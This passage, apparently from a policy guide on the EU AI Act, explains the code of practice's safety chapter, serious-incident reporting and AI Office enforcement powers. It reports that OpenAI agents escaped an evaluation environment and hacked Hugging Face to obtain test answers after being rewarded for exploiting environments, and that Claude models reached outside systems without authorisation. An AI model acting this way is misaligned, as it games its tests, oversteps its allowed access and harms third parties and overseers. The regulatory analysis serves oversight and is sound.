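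The company begins its analysis of each risk with information that doesn't depend on the model, such as scientific literature, past incidents and interviews with experts. It then tests the model. Samwald and colleagues list methods ranging from sets of questions to human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. They also list "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a harmful trait so that they can study it. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions can reveal only what its writers thought of.

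A model may do poorly on a test only because the testers did not try hard enough. Signatories must therefore use what the code calls model elicitation, a systematic effort to bring out everything the model can do. Testers may fine-tune the model, give it tools or let it reason for longer. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario, and test it with tools that match those it will have in real products. In the pathogen scenario, asking the finished chatbot a few questions and recording that it refuses would not be enough.

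Test results must also be accurate and reproducible, and they must hold outside the test environment. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate length for most evaluations. Testers should have access, as appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because testing only the protected version would not show what happens if someone removes the safeguards.

Risk modelling connects test results with real-world harm. For the pathogen scenario, the developer would break the path to an attack into stages, identify the stages where the model gives real help, and consider what other obstacles remain. The developer would then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

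The code accepts risk estimates expressed in numbers or in words. A company could put the chance of a certain kind of attack at 1–2% a year and the damage at €10–50 billion, implying an expected loss of between €100 million and €1 billion a year. It could also call the risk "moderate". Rough numbers may suggest more precision than the evidence supports, but a word is harder to check, and the AI Office can't easily tell whether one company's "moderate" is lower than another's.

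### When the company needs an external evaluator

For each systemic risk, the Code of Practice normally requires evaluations by qualified external evaluators as well as internal tests. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. They also need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and the company must give them the time, information and access they need to do the job.

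A company can do without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The newer model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The company also must not foresee any materially different way the newer model could cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. This exception saves work on smaller or cheaper versions of a model that has already gone through the full process. A model released before the code came out can also serve as a reference, even if it never went through that process, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

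The company may also go ahead without an external evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may matter a lot, because few people are both able to test the most advanced models and independent of the companies that make them. It also gives companies a slight incentive to search badly, although they must justify the lack of an evaluator in the Model Report.

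After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's chain of thought if there is one, and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing. It also may not hold back their findings for more than 30 business days, except where publication would, for example, increase the risk.

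### Risk tiers and the decision to release

A tier describes a level of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) sees tiers as useful because their "definite thresholds" trigger stronger precautions and simplify the chain of decisions. Under the code, tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached, so the company always has to plan for a more dangerous model than its current one.

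OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of biological and chemical weapons risk. At the lowest tier, a model offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help. At the middle tier, it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. At the top tier, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological agent from start to finish without human intervention.

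OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the middle tier if it works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests.

OpenAI's summary gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four compulsory risks. The code allows a company to use other criteria only for risks outside those four, so OpenAI does not appear to meet this part of the code unless the full Framework contains tiers that the summary leaves out. The company argues that monitoring after release works better against this risk than testing beforehand. That may be true, since influence campaigns depend heavily on how people use a model, but the code makes no exception for it.

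After the tests, the company decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that might fail. OpenAI has applied this idea by treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out.

If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not proceed. It can hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it from the market. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a company may have to stop training a model it hasn't released.

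### Safeguards and the security of model weights

The code gives eight examples of safety measures and leaves the choice to the company. They include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, checking inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The measures must withstand deliberate attacks and suit the way the company releases the model. An output filter on the company's servers is of little use if anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

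The security rules are more specific and mainly protect a model's parameters, also called weights, because anyone who steals them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Each signatory must define which attackers it will keep out, including at least insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The code doesn't explicitly require protection against a large country's intelligence service, but a signatory must take account of any other attacker it expects.

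To meet this goal, the company keeps a register of everywhere the parameters are stored, encrypts them, and, at least every six months, reviews who may use them. It runs background checks on staff who could gain access and isolates models from the rest of its systems. It may replace any of the listed measures with another that achieves the same purpose.

A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, since protecting it would then achieve little. As open models improve, companies may therefore stop protecting older models that would have counted as dangerous a year or two earlier.

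### The Model Report and internal responsibility

The Framework covers a company's general approach, while a Model Report covers one particular model. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

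The code also requires the report to include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, a company can't choose only the flattering ones, and the AI Office may ask for more. The report must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, include any available reports from external evaluators, and outline the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

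The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or limit systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive information from that summary.

The chapter also covers who inside the company is responsible, which a signatory can satisfy by assigning four roles. A board committee or other independent body oversees risk management, and the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and may not run research or product development. An audit function checks whether the system works and reports to the board. At OpenAI, the board of its Irish subsidiary has the oversight role for EU purposes.

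Rules like these are common in banking. They make it harder for a head of product to release a model over objections that nobody else in the company has heard, though they do not guarantee a cautious decision. The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as employees saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

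### One model from planning to release

Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model has signed the safety chapter and has never had a systemic-risk model. On 1 March 2027 it plans a training run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and it wants to release the model on 15 November. The table shows the latest dates the Act and the code allow, along with a plausible testing schedule.

| Date | Step | Document |
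|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer plans the training run | Compute estimate |
| 15 March | It notifies the Commission | Notification |
| 12 April | It approves its Framework, within four weeks of the notification | Framework |
| 19 April | It gives the AI Office access, within five business days | Unredacted Framework |
| May to September | It trains the model and runs quick tests at the trigger points | Test records |
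| 2 to 27 August | It searches for external evaluators | Public call |
| 4 to 29 October | Internal and external teams carry out the full evaluations | Test results and external reports |
| 15 November | It releases the model | Model Report and, where necessary, a public summary |
| 15 May 2028 | It updates the report, after six months | New Model Report with a list of changes |
| 15 November 2028 | It reviews the Framework, after 12 months | Framework assessment |

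If the October tests put the model in a higher tier than the developer expected, and the safeguards for that tier are not ready, the developer has to delay the release. It then adds the safeguards and reassesses the risks, but need not repeat the parts of the assessment that are still valid.

The AI Office has the Framework almost seven months before release, but it may not receive the Model Report until the day the model comes out. The developer can submit the Model Report up to 15 business days later, on 6 December, if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for release and any developments that change the wider risk, but it can leave out the full test results. The code does not require the developer to wait for the AI Office's approval.

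The six-monthly update applies only if the model is still among the developer's most capable. The developer can skip it if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. If the developer gives the model powerful new tools that materially change what it can do, the developer must complete a new assessment and update the report before customers get those tools. A serious incident can also require an update, in addition to a separate incident report. The developer keeps its technical documentation for at least ten years after release.

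### Should developers set their own limits?

The main objection to the safety chapter is that it leaves the most important decision to the companies. The code does not say what level of capability or probability of disaster would make a release unacceptable. Each company defines its own risk tiers, chooses the safeguards for each tier and judges the results. It also earns money from the release and may fear that a competitor will release a model first, so it has good reason to set limits that its next model can meet.

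CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must at least set their criteria in advance. A developer that has promised certain safeguards for a tier can't quietly drop them once the test results are in. It can update its Framework, but it must record what changed and why, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of its approval. The AI Office would therefore learn of a weaker limit, though possibly only after the company had adopted it.

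The drafters reply that the science is too young for fixed limits. The nearest statement of this in the code is a recital that describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge". Samwald and colleagues add that if a company can achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, others should consider adopting its method. A detailed limit written in July 2025 might have tied everyone to tests that soon became useless.

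This reply is convincing for manipulation and loss of control, where even OpenAI regards its own approach as exploratory. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where OpenAI can describe in a sentence or two the point at which a model becomes dangerous. A regulator could have written a similar description and attached minimum safeguards to it without prescribing any particular test. The code also includes the precautionary principle, which treats gaps in the evidence as a reason for more care. If nobody can measure a risk well, regulators have a reason to avoid precise numbers, but hardly a reason to leave the decision to the developer that profits from the release.

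Setting a fixed limit on acceptable risk would also have been legally difficult for the drafters. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* stresses that the code can only explain how to meet existing duties, and the Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. A fixed limit might have strengthened Meta's complaint and led some of the code's signatories not to sign.

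The code may change what companies do even though it sets no fixed limits. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published the same week as the code, predicted that it would make their practices safer. A company must now explain in writing why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can reject a poor explanation. The Office also receives the unredacted Framework of every company that signed the chapter and has a systemic-risk model, so it can see when one company sets a much looser limit than the rest. If most of them come to set the same limit, the next review of the code could make it a common minimum.

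## How serious incidents are reported, and what the incidents of 2026 tested

A Model Report explains why a developer considers a model's risks acceptable. If the model then causes serious harm, its provider must file a separate incident report. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must send this information to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

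### What counts as a serious incident

The Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

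DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. It doesn't define, for example, how much damage makes harm to property serious. The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models, so a model's provider may have to judge harm caused by a product that another firm built.

All four results are harms that have already happened. If a model tried to copy itself to an outside server and failed, the attempt would not meet the definition, although the AI Office would surely want to know about it. Several American state laws have the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically and that three of the four categories require actual harm. They would prefer to base the duty to report on how much governments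 could learn about the risks from the information.

The code of practice partly closes this gap. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code uses the term "near misses", which does not appear in the Act. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess their Framework or update a Model Report after one. But they don't have to file an incident report about a near miss, so the AI Office may not learn of it until months later.

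### Deadlines and contents of the reports

Article 55 of the Act doesn't specify how many days developers have to report a serious incident. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines that depend on the harm, and Article 73 sets similar ones for high-risk systems.

| Harm | Systemic-risk models (code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
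| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The code's reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it, so the company can't wait for proof.

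The five-day deadline matters most for the events of 2026 because the Act's list of serious incidents does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that a break-in that injures nobody and destroys nothing is not a serious incident under the Act. A signatory to the code would find it hard to argue this while claiming to follow the code.

The first report covers the basic facts: when the incident happened, what harm it did and to whom, the chain of events, which model was involved, and what the company has done or plans to do about it. The root cause analysis can come later. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the records for at least five years.

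Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model learns on 3 March 2028 that its model took part in a serious attack on a software company's network. Its first report is due by 8 March. If it files that day and the incident remains unresolved, updates are due by 5 April and 3 May. If the developer resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

The reporting deadline depends on what the company knows, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. The code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to look for incidents. They must follow sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other firms a clear way to report problems.

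Neither Article 55 nor the code sets a deadline for the AI Office to respond to a report. The Office can ask questions, and use its formal powers if the answers are poor. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said in September 2026 that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies one less reason to stay silent, but they can still be investigated over what they report.

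### Incidents with high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems report under Article 73 to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened. If a CV-ranking tool used by a supermarket chain systematically rejected women, the software firm that provides it would report to the authority in the chain's country, probably as a breach of fundamental-rights law. Providers have 15 days to report, or two days for a widespread infringement, meaning one that harms people in several member states.

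The procedure is stricter than the one for models in two respects. The provider must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so under the AI Act their makers report only breaches of fundamental-rights law.

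Under the AI Omnibus, some of these reports go to the AI Office, because it now supervises systems that providers build on their own models. The Office can then compare an incident report with what the provider has told it about the model.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the Commission consulted on draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 between 26 September and 7 November 2025. Article 73 will matter in practice only when the rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, from December 2027. The Commission has a separate template for systemic-risk models, and the duty to report incidents with those models was already in force in the summer of 2026, when two companies' models broke into other organisations' systems.

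### The incidents of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. At first it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI said the attack came from agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The agents had left a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

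Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's own account, published on 26 August, also reports that in training the company had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A root-cause analysis should contain this kind of information. It also belongs in a Model Report, since the code treats a model's tendencies as a source of risk.

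OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 July that, in these runs, three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. It regarded this mainly as an operational failure rather than an alignment failure.

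### What the EU knew, and when

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. He used the case to call for a more active AI Office (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said Europe had responded with "silence" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

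The Commission knew more than Benifei's remark suggests. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026), a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Benifei was probably right about Parliament and the public. Article 55 does not require the AI Office to pass reports on to either, so even a member of Parliament who helped write the law may first learn of an incident from a company's website.

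The official gave no date for OpenAI's notification, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the code's five-day deadline. They would also need to know when OpenAI became aware of its models' role. Constantin writes that an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet in late May, and that staff let the evaluation continue after a monitoring alert on 27 June. On the most natural reading of the code, neither event started the five-day period for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI did not yet know of any harm to that company. So, on that reading, a company can know a lot about a dangerous situation before it has to report anything.

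Two other incidents came to light in September. In one, OpenAI's agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent security researchers said the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv found that OpenAI had formally reported neither incident, and suggested that the company might be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

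Accounts of the German website incident differ. Hennis writes that OpenAI did file a serious incident report about it and that Regnier confirmed this. Euractiv's version is probably more reliable, because Euractiv is a news outlet that had covered Regnier's warning, while Hennis writes for a training company. Hennis does make a good argument that the incident was hard to fit into the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody was hurt and the website was a dormant wiki. The RubyGems case is less clear. If the researchers are right, it was at least a near miss and perhaps an attempted cyberattack, but the Act requires harm, and the code's five-day deadline applies only to serious breaches.

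So far the AI Office has relied on companies, victims and outside researchers to find incidents. In October, members of the scientific panel told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

### Does the Act cover a model before release?

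OpenAI may not have had to report even the Hugging Face breach. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity".

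On a plain reading, these rules do not cover an unreleased model in an internal test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the reporting duty probably does not cover the breach, although he calls it the most consequential AI security incident so far. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He considers it a stretch to say that a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development.

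The Commission accepts that it can't police ordinary tests. But one of its officials told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator should be able to act, but it doesn't solve the problem with the wording. A company supplies a product on purpose, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

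A better argument starts from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The Digital SME Alliance points out that because the model was available in Europe, its provider had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents. OpenAI could reply that it had not released the version it was testing, which had reduced safeguards. But the Commission's guidelines treat everything from the same large pre-training run as one model, so removing safeguards doesn't create a new one. The same rule might even cover the unreleased model, which according to Constantin did most of the work, if it came from the same run as a product on the market. It is not publicly known whether it did.

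Article 55 also supports the Commission's position. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. If providers must manage risks from development, an exemption for activity during development can't cover everything. The Act also requires companies to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before they have finished training it, and to carry out adversarial tests. It would be odd for the law to require such tests but not cover the danger they might pose to other people.

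The code is clearer than the Act because its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to assess and limit systemic risk along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the code can't extend the law to models that Article 2(8) excludes. In this dispute, it is mainly useful as evidence of how the Commission, the drafters and the companies understood the Act in 2025.

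MLex (2026) reports that the Commission said internal use, such as the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, might also count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. The guidelines already count internal use if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial chatbot might meet the first condition. It is less clear whether an evaluation run only to measure a model's abilities would count.

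Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks that the existing law should be enough, but that legislators would have to update it if a broad reading of the exemption prevailed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

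The Commission has a reasonably strong case against OpenAI because one of the models was already on the market. It would have a much weaker case against a company whose escaped model shared nothing with its products. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, similarly conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future incidents may not be. Arnold and Llerena expect the models that developers use internally to be more capable than those they sell, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards, which could widen this gap in reporting.

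Küsters suggests the Commission could clarify the duty through the code or through guidance on Article 55, or create a separate channel for reporting incidents that occur before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Guidance would be quicker than a change to the law, but a company could still challenge the Commission's interpretation in court.

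### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's tone had hardened by 11 September, when Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The AI Office had sent providers its first formal information requests in August. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

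In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, as reported by the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

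The question about the number of incidents suggests the Commission did not think it had a full list. The question about monitoring is relevant beyond the summer's events, because a company that can't follow what its model is doing may not notice the next incident in time to report it.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and the Commission's response that it had only sent information requests and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An investigation on that basis would rely on the duty to manage risks from development, so the Commission would not have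 to show that either company had missed an incident-reporting deadline. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation or found that either company had broken the Act.

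## How the AI Office checks a model provider

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test their models, require changes and impose fines. The AI Office usually talks to the company before using any of these powers.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
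| Technical compliance dialogue | At any time | Regular since 2025 |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance, or when the scientific panel needs it for its work | More than 30 companies in August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None announced |
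| Corrective measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | After finding an intentional or negligent breach | None announced |

The steps become more severe, but the Commission can skip some of them. For example, if a company ignores a request for information, the Commission could fine it without ever testing its model.

### Technical compliance dialogues

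In a technical compliance dialogue, the AI Office and a company discuss how the company assesses and limits the risks of its models, with the aim of improving those methods. These talks remain the AI Office's preferred tool, and the European Commission's FAQ page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says they are expected to continue or intensify. A company does not risk a fine for refusing to talk, but it would probably receive a formal request soon afterwards.

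Companies that cooperate informally can avoid a formal request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen's explanation that the first formal requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. But in informal talks the company decides what to show, and outsiders learn little about what the AI Office asked for or received.

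The Act also lets the AI Office invite a company to a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures. The company does not have to accept, but the invitation restarts the time limit for the Commission to impose a fine. The company can use the dialogue to offer binding commitments.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel shows it needs for its own work.

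A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, therefore recommends that companies decide in advance who will handle requests and who will check the answers for accuracy.

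The Commission has set out the procedure in more detail in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, two weeks before the first requests. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation.

According to a recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), providers should also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation where the Act gives them too little protection. These include the right to know the reasons for a decision and, unless the matter is urgent, to comment before the authority makes it.

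### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv broke the news on 26 August, after an interview with Virkkunen. The same day, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Reports from 1 September describe the same requests, not a second round. One of them, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), quotes a written statement by Virkkunen that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply.

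The requests covered copyright and safety. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had previously found that many companies published only sketchy summaries or none.

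The safety questions went to some of the developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name them. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models, both online and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- how much access they give external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

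Borak's account suggests that all the companies received questions on both subjects. Mätzler, whose account is more precise and fits Euractiv's, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties. Most of the 30 or so companies therefore probably had to answer only the questions that apply to every general-purpose model.

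The safety questions closely match the code of practice, which requires signatories to guard against theft by AI models and to give independent evaluators access. A signatory should already have most of the answers in its Framework and Model Reports, while a company that has not signed the code would have to compile them from other documents.

### Does a company have to answer a "simple request"?

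Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Article 75a, which the AI Omnibus added to the Act's rules on AI systems, distinguishes between a simple request and a request by decision. A company must answer a request by decision but may decline a simple request. If it chooses to answer a simple request, the Commission can fine it for giving incorrect or misleading information.

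Article 91, which covers models, does not make this distinction. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and a provider that fails to comply can be fined under the Act. Virkkunen told the European Parliament before August that requests for information would "become mandatory" once the powers took effect.

Euractiv describes a gentler procedure. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission may well intend to proceed this way, but the Act does not require it to ask twice. It is safest for a model provider to assume that it must answer the first request in full, whatever the request is called. An untrue answer can lead to a fine in any case.

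### Testing the model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so only if the information it has requested is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk that affects the EU, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.

Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples reports that its model gives a novice almost no help in making a pathogen, but its test records don't contain enough evidence to support that claim. The AI Office could then decide to evaluate the model and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

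The implementing regulation states more explicitly that the Commission can request the model's weights, the source code, access to the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is working. This can include every level of access that the company's own employees have. With the weights, testers could remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and then measure what it can do. The company could also let them do this on its own servers, without giving them a copy of the weights.

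Some of the rules seem designed to stop a company from undermining the tests. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection, since an evaluation with thousands of questions is impractical if each answer takes an hour. It can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the testers do, because a company that could read the questions might train its model on them or prepare its defence before the AI Office had finished.

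The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire contractors under the EU's procurement rules. When it checks their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or another provider during at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically exclude everyone who has such ties.

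The experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate information security, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. The provider can object to an expert in writing. The Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, so a suspicion of bias is unlikely to be enough.

### Corrective measures

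If the Commission finds a problem, it can turn to *Article 93* in the European Commission's edition of the Act. It may request that a provider:

- take measures to comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it

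The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can require safeguards against a systemic risk, but the article sets no such condition for taking the model off the market. In practice, the Commission would still need strong evidence to remove a model, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

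A recall would work well for a model that customers reach through an API, since the provider can switch it off. It would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because the provider could take down its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers.

A provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. It might promise to add monitoring and to limit a risky feature to vetted customers. If the Commission accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. He thinks that early and public commitments could produce real improvements without years of litigation, but that vague promises would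 show companies that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. If a provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it has closed.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a ban on making a model available. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement (the evidence points to a breach at first sight).

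The power to order interim measures may be the most useful one in a case like the Hugging Face breach, but its legal basis is open to dispute. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A company whose model it blocked could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators had not granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only settles when it may do so.

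### How large a fine can be

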